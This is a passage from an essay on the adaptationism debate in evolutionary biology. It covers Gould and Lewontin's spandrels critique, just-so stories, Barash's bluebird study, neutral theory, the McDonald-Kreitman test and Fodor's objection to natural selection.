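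Zhang's worry about sampling is harder to answer. A statistician can estimate the proportion of red beads in a box by drawing some at random, but biologists have no complete set of traits to draw from. They disagree about whether the eyes of different species are one trait or many, and they cannot sample features that nobody has yet identified as traits. If they sampled only traits already studied, the result would partly reflect which research had received funding.

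Adaptationists could avoid much of this difficulty by making a narrower claim, for example about the sex ratios of parasitic wasps, since biologists can list and sample those species. Godfrey-Smith allows such restricted forms of adaptationism, but he warns against choosing a field where adaptive explanations are likely to work and then citing their success there as evidence about all of biology.

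Some adaptationists claim only that selection is usually the most important of several causes. Zhang replies that biologists often cannot rank the causes. For example, a gene may have a harmful effect and a larger beneficial one. Selection spreads the gene, and the harmful trait spreads with it. Both selection and the link between the two effects are necessary for the trait to spread, and there is no way to say how much each contributed. The biologist Richard Dawkins has argued that selection can favour other genes that break such a link. This is possible, but mutations are not more likely to arise because they would be useful, and a link that selection might break one day still affects what evolves until then. Zhang shows that this and similar cases are common, though he cannot say what proportion of all traits they make up, because estimating it would require the same unobtainable sample.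 The general empirical claim therefore remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Whether apparent design is the big question

Dawkins is also Godfrey-Smith's main example of someone who accepts the explanatory claim without the empirical one. When Kimura argued that drift accounts for most molecular variation, Dawkins saw no threat to his own view. Changes without adaptive value might be common, he wrote in 1986, "but only in the boring parts of evolution". Even if selection explained only one per cent of molecular change, those changes could be the ones that built eyes and wings. Godfrey-Smith adds that Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett sometimes go further and suggest that good design is everywhere. This is an empirical claim about how much selection has shaped, so they have to answer the usual objections about drift and constraints.

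The argument for giving selection this special place is that nothing else could produce complex functional organisation, in which many parts work together to do something useful. A rough calculation shows why drift alone is a poor candidate. In a population of 10,000 animals with two copies of each gene, a new mutation begins as one copy in 20,000. If it makes no difference to fitness, each of the 20,000 copies has the same chance of being the one from which all later copies descend, so the mutation has a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking over. A mutation with a one per cent advantage has about a 1 in 50 chance, 400 times higher. If a structure needs ten such mutations to spread one after another, selection makes the series about 10²⁶ times more likely.

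This calculation assumes that every step is an improvement. If an intermediate step lowers fitness, selection works against it, and the population may need drift to get past it, as Wright proposed. Selection also depends on mutations for its variants. The argument therefore gives good reason to think complex organisation requires selection, but it does not show that selection can produce it unaided. It also compares selection only with chance. Anyone who thinks physical or developmental processes could generate complex working structures would have to show how. Godfrey-Smith calls that position fairly radical and assumes the standard Darwinian answer without examining the alternative.

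Complex design is also a poor guide to where selection has acted. Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, takes up the biologists Jon Seger and William Stubblefield's point that many adaptations are nothing like watches. The number of eggs in a clutch and the share of sons in a brood, for example, are single numbers that would lead nobody to suspect a designer. Selection shapes these traits too, and a biologist who looked only for intricate mechanisms would miss them.

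Explaining design need not be the main task of biology, even if only selection can explain complex design. Godfrey-Smith objects that finding an eye more impressive than a toenail may be a fact about us and not about nature. Toenails are as real as eyes and have an evolutionary history too. Other biologists have chosen other central questions, such as why life is so diverse or how all species are related. When people told Kimura that neutral genes were unimportant because they had nothing to do with adaptation, he replied that science aims at the truth and that his theory was valuable if it was true.

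Dawkins and Dennett argue that apparent design was a serious reason to believe in a creator before Darwin, so a theory that explains it without one changes our whole picture of the world. Godfrey-Smith agrees that this gives selection a special place in philosophy. But this philosophical importance doesn't give selection any extra power in an evolving population, and it gives biologists no reason to change how they describe the interaction between selection and development. How much apparent design matters depends on what one wants a theory of evolution for, and experiments on organisms can't decide that.

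### Whether to look for a function first

The biologist Ernst Mayr defended the methodological claim against Gould and Lewontin in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also accepted the explanatory claim but explicitly rejected the empirical one. He argued mainly from the method's past success, writing that for centuries every advance in physiology had been based on asking what an organ is for. "Every" is an exaggeration, but the question has often been fruitful.

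Looking for an adaptation can also help when the trait differs slightly from what the biologist expected, because the biologist can use the size and direction of the error to decide where to look next. For example, researchers found a mistaken assumption about the route the sperm takes because the first dung fly model made poor predictions for the smallest males. But the method still needs the empirical claim to be at least partly true. Maynard Smith admitted in 1978 that optimisation methods would be useless if organisms were not fairly well adapted to survive and reproduce.

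Dennett made a bolder case. He described the study of organisms as reverse engineering, which means working out a mechanism's design from the tasks it performs. He pointed out that biologists had often been baffled by apparently bad design, then found that they had underestimated it. He concluded that adaptationist thinking is "not optional" and that the life sciences and medicine would collapse without it. His examples support the milder conclusion that biologists should not give up on finding a function too soon. They cannot show how often persistence succeeds, because they leave out the cases in which nobody found a function. Godfrey-Smith also distrusts any claim that science must use one particular approach. In 1790 Immanuel Kant declared it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws alone, but Darwin published the *Origin* less than seventy years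 later.

Reverse engineering can also make a hypothesis seem better supported than it is. Downes describes its use in Evolutionary Psychology, a school that explains behaviour by mental mechanisms that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Devendra Singh, for example, proposed that men prefer women with a waist-to-hip ratio of about 0.7 because this preference helped ancestral men choose fertile mates. Ancestral men did face the problem of choosing fertile mates, and the preference would have helped to solve it. That makes the hypothesis worth testing, but it does not rule out other sources of the preference.

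The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd thinks the trouble begins with the question researchers ask. As Zhang reports her argument, a methodological adaptationist asks "What is the function of this trait?", and every answer names a function. If one proposed function fails, the natural next step is to propose another, and the method has no rule for when to stop. The method also makes it hard to weigh evidence for other explanations, since these do not answer the question. Lloyd would ask instead which evolutionary factors account for the trait's form and distribution. The trait could then be an adaptation, a by-product or the result of drift.

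Her main example is the female orgasm. She supports an explanation that Donald Symons proposed in 1979, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Selection strongly favours orgasm in men, because without it they do not reproduce. The tissue responsible forms in the embryo long before the sexes differ, and both sexes keep it. Women can therefore have orgasms because selection favoured them in men. On this account, the female orgasm has no evolutionary function, so a researcher who asks only what it is for could reject one function after another without ever considering the right explanation.

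The shared tissue shows that female orgasm could exist without selection for it in women, but selection may still have acted on it in women, because a trait that begins as a by-product can later become useful. To choose between the explanations, researchers must also test the proposed functions, as methodological adaptationists recommend. These adaptationists could meet part of Lloyd's objection by deciding in advance which results would end the search for a function. But they would still need evidence about development, and her question is a reason to collect it from the start.

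The best advice for one researcher may also not be the best for a whole field. If some biologists begin with function and others with development, they are less likely to all miss the same explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this possible benefit of dividing the work as an argument against methodological adaptationism, though the argument counts only against recommending the method to every biologist.

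### Novick's case for a single claim

Novick accepts that the three claims are logically independent but argues that there is only one kind of adaptationism, the explanatory kind. In her view, defenders of either of the other claims always rely on the idea that adaptation is the big question.

Her argument against the empirical claim begins with two meanings of the question "Why did this trait evolve?" It can mean why the trait evolved instead of an available alternative, which selection can often explain. It can also mean why the trait evolved instead of a form that never arose. Vertebrates have evolved many kinds of fins and limbs, but a fin has become a limb only once. Selection may explain each kind of limb, while the rarity of the change from fin to limb may depend on the gene networks that control development.

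Orzack and Sober's test addresses only why one of the available alternatives evolved rather than the others. Novick says that if adaptationists claim only that selection explains this outcome, structuralists, who explain evolutionary patterns by how organisms develop, can agree with them. But if adaptationists say that explaining this outcome is the same as explaining the trait, they are making the explanatory claim, because they have decided which question matters.

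She treats the methodological claim similarly. Looking for adaptations first may be a good way to find them, but calling it the best way to do evolutionary biology assumes that finding adaptations is the field's main purpose. Novick sees this assumption in Mayr's reply to Gould and Lewontin. Mayr said that all their alternatives to adaptation were "ultimately based on natural selection" and therefore belonged to the adaptationist programme. His reply makes sense only if the other causes matter solely for their contribution to adaptation.

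Even if Novick is right that adaptationists have always justified the other two claims by the explanatory one, those claims need not be forms of it. A doctor may recommend exercise because it prevents heart disease, but the recommendation is not a claim about heart disease, and another doctor could give the same advice to help patients sleep.

Novick bridges this gap with the rule that a claim is not a kind of adaptationism if a structuralist could accept it. She admits that her argument has the form of a "No True Scotsman", in which someone protects a generalisation by refusing to count the exceptions, but she argues that the rule makes the best sense of the historical debates. It fits many of the people involved, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most adaptationists hold all three views.

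But the methodological claim can pass Novick's test without relying on the explanatory one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that looking for adaptation is the most direct way to find the cause of a trait, whatever that cause turns out to be. A biologist could believe this while asking Lloyd's neutral question and having no opinion about which problem in biology is the biggest. Structuralists who begin by working out which forms development can produce would disagree with her. To settle the disagreement, they would have to find out which starting point leads to the right explanation more often.

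Novick's argument is stronger against the empirical claim, because every test must specify what the models are to predict, and Orzack and Sober chose something that models based on selection predict well. A fairer test would also cover broad patterns, such as how rarely fins become limbs. If models based on selection also predicted these patterns better, that would count against structuralists on their own subject, without anyone having to rank the questions.

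Novick believes that the explanatory claim is indefensible and concludes that every kind of adaptationism is therefore indefensible too. That conclusion holds only for adaptationists who have no other grounds for their view. A claim that loses one justification may still be true, and Novick allows that modest empirical and methodological claims would remain defensible. Biologists who stopped regarding adaptation as the big question would still need to find out whether selection explains a given trait.

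## Just-so stories and what counts as evidence of selection

To find out whether selection explains a trait, biologists need evidence that could have counted against selection. Gould and Lewontin complained that their colleagues often did without such evidence. They wrote that they would object less strongly to the adaptationist programme if biologists who proposed an adaptation could, at least in principle, end up rejecting it. Critics call an explanation a "just-so story" when people accept it because it is plausible, without testing it against rival explanations. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, one of which says the elephant got his trunk when a crocodile pulled on his nose.

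As an argument, the charge runs as follows:

1. Biologists can always think of a plausible adaptive story for a trait.
2. When one story fails, they replace it with another adaptive story, or trust that somebody will find one.
3. When a story is consistent with natural selection, they treat this as confirmation.
4. Therefore, no observation would lead them to conclude that a trait is not an adaptation.

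This argument is about how biologists work, so it does not show that any particular story is false. Biologists who work this way can reject individual stories, and have rejected several of those Gould and Lewontin cite, but they never reject the assumption that some adaptive story must be right.

### Replacing one story with another

Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells made the shells stronger, and later that they kept out large particles. They first explained horns, antlers and tusks as weapons against predators, and later as a product of competition between males. Gould and Lewontin accept that the newer explanations may all be right. They object that when one function fails, biologists look only for another function. (They also warn that some supposed traits, such as the human chin, may not be separate things at all.)

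Some biologists kept assuming adaptation even when they had no new story. In 1978 Costa and Bisol expected genetic variation in deep-sea animals to depend on how stable their environment was, but found no such relationship. They suggested that animals of different phyla (major animal groups) have different adaptive strategies, an explanation that would have fitted almost any result.

Alfred Russel Wallace had defended adaptation in a similar way in 1899. Land snails differ in colour and shape even where they seem to share an environment. Wallace argued that slight differences in plants, insects, sunshine or wind, too small for us to recognise, might matter greatly to a snail. He may have been right about some snails, but his explanation can't be checked if nobody can recognise the differences it depends on.

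Gould and Lewontin also criticise biologists for asking only what use a structure has. They give the example of a *Tyrannosaurus* model in Boston's Museum of Science. Half of its label was about how the animal used its tiny front legs, which, according to the label, may have helped it get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin do not doubt that it used them for something, but its ancestors had longer front legs, and a use for small legs does not explain why they shrank.

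### Barash's bluebirds

In 1976 David Barash published a study of mountain bluebirds that Gould and Lewontin treat as a clear case of mistaking consistency for confirmation. Barash placed a stuffed male near each of two nests while the resident male was away looking for food. He did this three times, ten days apart, once before the female had laid her eggs and twice afterwards. Each time he counted how often the returning male aggressively approached the model and his mate. The first time, both males were very aggressive towards the model and less so, though still substantially, towards their mates. Aggression towards the model then fell steadily, and aggression towards the mates fell almost to zero.

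Barash explained this by the risk of raising another male's young. Before the female lays, a strange male near the nest may already have mated with her, so the returning male gains by driving the stranger away and, if other females are available, by replacing his mate. After she has laid, the stranger can no longer father those eggs. Barash concluded that his results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

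Gould and Lewontin agreed that they were, but pointed out that the males might simply have learned that the model was harmless. Barash always showed the model for the first time before laying, so he could not separate the effect of the eggs from the effect of familiarity. The two explanations disagree only about a case he did not include:

| When the male sees the model | If he is guarding his paternity | If he learns that the model is harmless |
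|---|---|---|
| For the first time, before laying | Attacks | Attacks |
| Again, after laying | Mostly ignores it | Mostly ignores it |
| For the first time, after laying | Mostly ignores it | Attacks |

Bayes's rule shows why the missing case matters. Evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If the decline that Barash saw had a 90 per cent chance under both hypotheses, the ratio is one and his observations leave the odds unchanged. But suppose that a male who first meets the model after the eggs are laid has a 90 per cent chance of attacking it if familiarity explains the decline, and only a 10 per cent chance if paternity does. A single attack would then multiply the odds in favour of familiarity by nine.

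Even if males had ignored a model they first saw after laying, this would have ruled out only familiarity as the reason for their reduced aggression. Males may become less aggressive later in the season for other reasons, such as hormonal changes. To test the paternity explanation, a researcher could keep some males away from their mates during the fertile period and see whether those males stayed aggressive longer.

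Morton and colleagues repeated the study in 1978 with a related species, the eastern bluebird, and added a stuffed female. They had hoped to confirm Barash's conclusion, but no male at any stage of nesting approached his mate aggressively after examining the model. The females attacked the female model more than the males attacked the male one, and one female flew off with the model's head.

Morton and colleagues then proposed that unmated females are scarce among eastern bluebirds but common among mountain bluebirds. If so, an eastern male would do better to keep his mate, whereas a mountain male could drive his away and easily find another. They concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory, as they presumed "any careful study would". The remark may be partly a joke, but Gould and Lewontin took it seriously and asked what use a theory is if careful study cannot show it to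 be wrong.

The new result did not refute Barash's explanation, because the birds belonged to another species and might really have behaved differently. Researchers could test the explanation based on scarce females by counting unmated females in both species, or by removing some females and recording how quickly their mates found new ones. It would be a mistake to treat the proposed difference as established before anyone had made such a comparison.

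### Whether replacing hypotheses is normal science

Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, replied that "storytelling" is an unflattering name for proposing hypotheses. By his account, George Williams's 1966 book gave biologists a better way to study social behaviour by discrediting careless explanations based on the good of the group. They could now ask how a behaviour benefits an individual or its relatives. Many rushed to use this approach and proposed hypotheses faster than anyone could test them. Queller calls this a normal part of science and compares it to a gold rush, in which prospectors stake their claims first and find out later which ones hold gold.

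Queller admits that the sociobiologists of the 1970s sometimes paid little attention to evidence. Otherwise, he says, nobody would have taken Gould and Lewontin's charge seriously. He also thinks that much of what the sociobiologists proposed had turned out to be sound by 1995. This is an informed impression, since he does not count the successes and failures.

Egeland (2022), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, explains the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of when scientists may reasonably keep an idea after a failed prediction. Scientists working within a research programme agree not to give up its central claims, which Lakatos called the hard core, and they add further assumptions to derive predictions. When a prediction fails, they revise these assumptions. On this account, biologists did nothing unusual when they replaced one proposed function with another.

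Lakatos thought that a revision counts as progress only if it also predicts new facts and some of these predictions succeed. The dung fly research meets this standard. After researchers corrected their model's assumption about the route that sperm takes, the model also predicted how copulation time changes with the size of the female. The proposal about scarce female bluebirds would meet the standard only if it led to a new prediction that turned out to be true.

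The psychologists Ketelaar and Ellis proposed that the hard core of evolutionary psychology consists of the general principles of evolution by natural selection. Egeland objects that this is far too broad, because it would put Gould and Lewontin's own approach in the same programme. His objection also exposes a weakness in the appeal to normal science. Biologists have excellent reasons to keep the general theory of natural selection when a study of bluebirds fails, but these are not reasons to assume that a particular habit of bluebirds is an adaptation.

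Egeland also doubts that evolutionary psychology is normal science. In normal science, as the historian Thomas Kuhn described it, researchers agree on the foundations of their field and solve puzzles within it. Evolutionary psychologists still disagree about whether the mind consists mainly of specialised mechanisms and whether selection acts on human groups. Egeland nevertheless thinks the field has produced interesting discoveries. If he is right about the disagreements, Queller's defence applies better to the study of insects and birds than to that of the human mind, where critics of sociobiology objected most strongly.

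### Untested stories on both sides

John Alcock, who studies animal behaviour, answered Gould in Boston Review by describing tests by adaptationists. One concerned the redback spider. During mating, the male somersaults into the female's jaws, and she may eat him. Gould had dismissed the idea that males of any species could benefit from letting their mates eat them. Maydianne Andrade tested it and found that a male fertilises more eggs if the female eats him. Females that have eaten a mate are also less likely to mate again soon, so his sperm has less competition. The hypothesis would have failed if Andrade had found that eaten males fathered no more young than survivors did.

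Alcock also accused Gould of telling untested stories of his own, including one about the blue-footed booby. This seabird lays two eggs several days apart. The older chick often pushes the younger one over the ring of droppings around the nest, and the parents ignore the younger chick until it dies. They seem to follow a simple rule of caring for chicks inside the ring and ignoring any outside it. Gould accepted that letting one chick die can help parents who can raise only one. But he suggested that the simple rule might be a non-adaptive consequence of the small brains that birds inherited from distant ancestors.

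Alcock counters this suggestion by citing the abilities of other birds. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, hide pine seeds across mountainsides, and in the laboratory some remembered their hiding places nine months later. This is good evidence that a small brain does not restrict birds to simple rules in general, but it does not show that the booby's rule is an adaptation, because a brain that can store many locations may still be poor at recognising a chick in the wrong place. The adaptive explanation would need evidence that parents who follow the rule raise more young than parents who bring chicks back, and Gould's would need evidence that boobies cannot follow a more flexible rule.

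The 1979 paper has the same weakness when it turns to *Tyrannosaurus*. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the front legs probably shrank because their growth was tied to that of the head and hind legs. They say biologists can test this by measuring how the sizes of body parts vary together, but they do not report such a test. Their suggestion is a hypothesis, like the idea that the animal used its front legs to get up, though theirs has the advantage of addressing why the legs shrank.

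These examples show that Gould also used plausible explanations without testing them, but they do not excuse Barash. If both sides do this, biologists have reason to ask both for better evidence.

### The complaint about rhetoric

Queller's title parodies Gould and Lewontin's, and much of his article criticizes how they persuade readers. He calls their paper a polemic and "a rhetorical masterpiece", and he notes that literary scholars had devoted a book, *Understanding Scientific Prose* (1993), to analysing it. He objects in particular to the comparison with Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, which makes adaptationists look foolish before readers have seen any biological evidence.

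Queller argues that Gould and Lewontin's comparison of adaptationists to Pangloss does not fit. In Voltaire's story, Pangloss has syphilis and explains that the disease was indispensable, because Columbus brought it back on the same voyages that gave Europe chocolate. Gould and Lewontin apply the joke to biologists who excuse every defect as part of the best possible whole. Queller replies that Pangloss treats syphilis as an unavoidable by-product of something else, rather than as useful in itself. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider this kind of explanation. Both readings fit the passage, so we cannot use the joke to decide which explanations of animals are correct.

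Queller deliberately uses the same methods. He makes fun of the Marxist sympathies of Gould and Lewontin and includes a song about them in the style of Gilbert and Sullivan. He then says he did this to show how colourful language can mislead, and warns readers not to conclude that Gould and Lewontin had only political motives.

His warning about rhetoric is reasonable. Gould and Lewontin chose striking examples but did not estimate how common such mistakes were, and vivid writing can make a few examples seem typical. But their style doesn't change the fact that Barash's study lacked a comparison.

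Later citations of the paper give some evidence of whether biologists changed their practice. According to Queller, Dorothy Winsor, a scholar of technical writing who contributed a chapter to the book, found that many researchers cite Gould and Lewontin, mention their alternatives, explain why these do not work in the case at hand and settle on an adaptive explanation. Queller takes this as a sign that the alternatives have not been very productive. It could also mean that researchers had begun to compare adaptation with its rivals, as Gould and Lewontin wanted, or that they had learned to dismiss the rivals briefly. One would have to examine the researchers' reasons to tell which. Queller thinks that biologists pay more attention to non-adaptive explanations than they used to, perhaps partly because of the paper.

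### A test that adaptation could fail

Research on circadian clocks, the internal timers that give organisms a daily rhythm, shows how biologists can do better than a plausible story. In *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution*, Jabbur, Dani and colleagues (2024) asked whether researchers in their own field had been telling just-so stories, even though an internal clock seems obviously useful on a planet with day and night.

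Jabbur and colleagues reviewed several kinds of evidence, some much weaker than others. If selection adjusts clocks to local conditions, clocks should vary with latitude, because day length and temperature do. In one large study of the plant *Arabidopsis*, samples from further north had clocks that ran more slowly when the plants received no outside signals. A study of a narrower range of latitudes found the opposite, and a third, of 27 samples from a wide range, did not find the first study's pattern either. They suggest that researchers need many samples, and that other influences may dominate within a narrow range. Like the proposal about female bluebirds, this explains a conflict after the fact, but researchers can check it by collecting more plants.

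Competition experiments give stronger evidence. Researchers mixed strains of cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) whose clocks had natural periods of 23, 25 or 30 hours. They kept some mixtures under artificial 22-hour days and others under 30-hour days. The strain whose period best matched the day length won, and a mutant could beat the normal strain if its clock matched better.

This design includes the kind of comparison that Barash left out. If the 30-hour mutant were simply unhealthy or simply more vigorous, the winner would be the same under both day lengths. Instead, the mutant's success depends on the length of the day, as the adaptive hypothesis predicts. Growing the strains together also matters, because a strain can grow as well as its rival when each is alone and still lose in competition.

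A similar experiment with mice is harder to interpret. Researchers released mice into outdoor enclosures. Some of the mice carried a gene variant that shortens the clock's period by two hours with one copy and four hours with two. The variant became less common over several generations, as expected if a clock that fits the natural day is an advantage. But the researchers could not give the mice outdoors a 20-hour day, in which the variant should help, so they could not rule out that it declined because of some other harmful effect.

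Even the experiments with bacteria measure fitness in modern strains under laboratory conditions. They show that a matching clock is an advantage under those conditions and that selection can favour it, but they do not show whether the first clocks evolved for the same reason.

### Neutral evolution as the default

For DNA sequences, biologists can compare selection with a rival explanation that makes numerical predictions, Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution. Under this theory, selection removes many harmful mutations, but most of the remaining differences within and between species have little or no effect on fitness and have spread by genetic drift. Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, argues that biologists should use neutral evolution as their null hypothesis, the default explanation they keep until the evidence rules it out.

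The theory predicts how quickly neutral differences should accumulate. Consider a population of *N* animals, each with two copies of a gene. If each copy has a probability *u* of acquiring a neutral mutation in each generation, 2*Nu* new mutations appear per generation. Each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. The expected number of new mutations per generation that will spread is therefore

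2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*

A large population produces more neutral mutations than a small one, but each is proportionally less likely to spread through the whole population. Neutral changes should therefore accumulate at the mutation rate regardless of population size.

Population size does matter for mutations that slightly affect fitness. Koonin uses the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. He puts it at about 10,000 to 100,000 for many animals and about a billion for bacteria. Selection in bacteria can therefore remove slightly harmful mutations that would drift almost freely in animals.

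Koonin uses this difference to explain introns, stretches inside a gene that cells cut out of the RNA copy before making a protein. Some introns are useful, and an adaptationist might say that this is why introns persist, but most contain no detectable genes and differ considerably even between closely related species. An intron also carries a small risk, because a mutation in the roughly 25 base pairs (the units of DNA) that guide the cutting can damage the gene. If each base pair mutates about once in 100 million generations, this lowers fitness by about 25 in 100 million. Multiplying that disadvantage by a population size of 100,000 gives 0.025, far below the level of about 1 at which selection becomes effective. On this estimate, introns can persist in animals without being useful, because selection is too weak to remove them.

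The choice of default also affects what researchers conclude about the whole genome. The ENCODE project announced that 80 per cent of the human genome is functional, and defenders point out that cells make RNA copies of nearly all their DNA. Koonin replies that comparisons between species indicate that selection has preserved only 6 to 9 per cent of mammalian DNA, and he puts the functional share at no more than 10 per cent. These comparisons could miss recently evolved functions, which have had little time to leave a trace, but such functions would have to cover an enormous amount of DNA to close the gap. Koonin warns that biologists who assume every sequence has a function may waste years looking for functions that do not exist.

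Assuming neutrality by default also biases conclusions. When models of selection and drift fit the data equally well, Orzack and Sober's rule favors selection, while Koonin's favors drift. A small study may miss selection that occurred, so biologists should not treat a failure to reject the neutral hypothesis as proof that it is true. Koonin's default is most reasonable for small populations and for changes with tiny effects. It would not have helped Barash, because the alternative to his explanation was learning, not drift.

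### Detecting selection in a gene

In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman introduced a test that compares two kinds of mutation in the same gene. Some mutations change an amino acid, one of the protein's building blocks. Others are silent, because the altered DNA still specifies the same amino acid. Researchers count each kind among the variants within one species and again among the fixed differences, which separate all sampled members of one species from all those of another.

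If every mutation in these counts is neutral, variants within a species are an earlier stage of the process that produces fixed differences, so the ratio of amino-acid changes to silent changes should be about the same within a species as between species. Seriously harmful mutations have little effect on the comparison, because selection removes them before they can add to either count. An advantageous mutation spreads quickly, so researchers seldom observe it while it still varies within a species, but it then remains as a fixed difference. Selection for new amino acids should therefore make the ratio higher between species than within them.

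Suppose that researchers find these numbers in an imaginary gene:

| | Amino-acid changes | Silent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Variants within a species | 10 | 40 |
| Fixed differences between species | 15 | 20 |

Within the species, there is one amino-acid change for every four silent ones. At the same ratio, the 20 silent fixed differences should come with 5 amino-acid differences, but there are 15. The test attributes the 10 extra differences to selection, which is two-thirds of the total:

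1 − (20 × 10) / (15 × 40) ≈ 0.67

With counts this small, researchers must also calculate how often chance alone would produce so large an excess.

The result also depends on the population history assumed in the neutral model. If the population used to be much smaller, drift could have fixed slightly harmful amino-acid changes. After the population grew, selection would keep similar changes rare. The fixed differences would then include an excess of amino-acid changes even though none was ever advantageous.

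Rubinov (2023) describes the general problem in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*. He calls an analysis circular if it almost always accepts the proposed model and researchers then accept the model because of the result. This can happen when they compare a new hypothesis only with a rival that leaves out facts they already know. A biologist who knows that a population has grown should therefore compare selection with a neutral model that includes the growth.

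In the imaginary gene, the test estimates that selection favoured about 10 of the 15 amino-acid differences, but it does not identify which ones or show what the altered protein did for the organism. A biologist who sees that the gene is active in the liver and concludes that selection improved digestion has added an untested story to the result. In their 2011 article *Molecular Spandrels*, Rowan Barrett and Hopi Hoekstra warned that biologists may be premature in calling a gene adaptive because its DNA has a pattern that fits selection, or because the gene affects a trait that seems important. Researchers must also find out what a particular variant changes in the organism and whether that change raises fitness, as the competition experiments did for mutations that alter the clocks of bacteria.

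## Spandrels and other by-products of selection

Selection can spread a trait without favouring it. Many genes affect more than one trait, and parts of a body often grow together, so selection on one trait may change others. Biologists call a trait that evolves this way a by-product. A spandrel, in Gould and Lewontin's sense, is the strictest kind of by-product, because it follows necessarily from the rest of the structure. Critics have disputed whether San Marco contains any, and biologists have found it hard to show that a particular trait of an organism is one.

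### The spaces under the dome

The central dome of San Marco in Venice rests on four rounded arches that meet at right angles. Between each pair of neighbouring arches and the rim of the dome is a tapering, roughly triangular space. In each of the four spaces, as Gould and Lewontin describe it, a mosaic shows an evangelist sitting above a man who represents one of four biblical rivers and pours water into the narrowing part. They point out that a round dome on four arches leaves these spaces whatever anyone plans to put in them. The artists fitted the mosaics to the spaces, so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics, and they divided the dome's circular design into quarters to match. The fan-vaulted ceiling of King's College Chapel in Cambridge likewise leaves a row of gaps along its midline. Some of the gaps hold carved Tudor roses, though nobody thinks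 the ceiling was built to display them.

Architects objected to the word "spandrel" because, strictly, it means the flat area between an arch and the rectangular frame around it, while the curved triangles under a dome are pendentives. *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* explains that the difference matters because flat spandrels do no important structural work, and so are leftovers, while pendentives hold up the dome. Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, pointed out in 1996 that pendentives carry the dome's weight down to the columns, and that heavy masonry behind each one keeps the dome from pushing the columns outwards. Olson (2019) calls pendentives perfect examples of adaptation.

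Dennett objected that the builders could have supported the dome on brackets or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners of a square, and argued that they preferred pendentives for their appearance. Houston (1997), in *Are the spandrels of San Marco really panglossian pendentives?*, also questioned the example. Mark's engineering analysis helps Gould and Lewontin against Dennett on this point, because brackets and squinches would have worked only for much smaller domes.

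In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould (1997) replied that he and Lewontin had described only the pendentives' number and shape as by-products. A round dome on four arches leaves four roughly triangular spaces, whatever function the pendentives serve. He proposed using "spandrel" for any "spaces left over", flat or curved.

This answers Mark, whose evidence concerns what the builders put in the spaces, not why the spaces were there. But it shows that "necessary" always means necessary given something else. The four triangles are unavoidable once a builder has decided on a round dome and four arches, but a flat roof would have left none. A biologist who calls a trait a spandrel must therefore say which other features she takes as given and show that any organism with those features must have the trait. Few biologists have done so. Olson finds virtually no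 examples of spandrels in the primary literature of the forty years after 1979. By-products in the looser sense, traits that changed because selection acted on something else, are much easier to find.

### Selection of and selection for

Sober explains the looser sense with a child's toy. Shelves divide a clear cylinder into layers, and each shelf has smaller holes than the one above it. The balls at the top come in several sizes, each with its own colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the cylinder, only the green balls reach the bottom.

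If a sieve lets only small balls fall to the bottom, and all the small balls are green, there is selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* small size, because size let them through. Small balls painted red would still fall to the bottom, and a large green ball would stay at the top. "Selection of" describes a result, and "selection for" names its cause. A trait is an adaptation only if there was selection for it. If there was only selection of it, it is a by-product.

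Gould and Lewontin give a biological example of a by-product. At least three times, in mites, flies and beetles, females that feed on short-lived fungus have evolved to reproduce while they are still larvae. Their young grow inside them and eat their way out. Selection favoured rapid breeding while the food lasted. The mothers' larval shape is a by-product of that selection and need not give them any advantage of its own.

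### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection can draw this distinction, most fully in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. If every animal has either both traits A and B or neither, and those with both leave more offspring, the two traits spread together. A complete record of births and deaths then fits "selection for A" exactly as well as "selection for B".

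A dog breeder whose fast dogs are all brown can still be selecting for speed rather than color, because she intends to breed fast dogs. Natural selection has no intentions. Fodor allowed that a law of nature could take the place of an intention, for example a law that one of two traits that occur together raises fitness and the other does not. But he thought biology had no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the rest of the animal and on where it lives. He concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot be used to identify which traits are selected for, and so cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do.

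The toy doesn't want anything either, but it sorts balls by size. The large balls stay at the top because they don't fit through the holes, and they would stay there whatever their colour. This depends only on facts about this cylinder and these balls, not on a general law that small things sink. Similarly, if crows find a nest because they see a white eggshell, the shell's whiteness caused the loss, even if every white shell also has a smell. An experimenter can check this by changing the colour but not the smell, much as Tinbergen did when he painted eggs, though the colour would be the cause even if nobody ran the experiment.

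When two traits always occur together, biologists cannot tell which one was selected just by counting survivors. Fodor was right about this, but he wrongly concluded that no other fact could identify the selected trait. His argument is a sound warning about evidence for any biologist who has only observed two traits together.

### A leaf with little air

Some traits are so closely connected that no experiment on living organisms is likely to separate them. Leverett, Borland and colleagues (2023) discuss one such case in *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism*. About seven per cent of vascular plants, many of them succulents, take in most of their carbon dioxide at night and store it in their cells as malic acid. In the heat of the day they close their pores to save water and use the stored supply. Their leaves contain unusually little air between the cells. Many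 researchers have thought this tight packing is an adaptation that slows the escape of carbon dioxide. Leverett and colleagues argue that it is a spandrel, a consequence of fitting as much cell volume as possible into the leaf to store acid.

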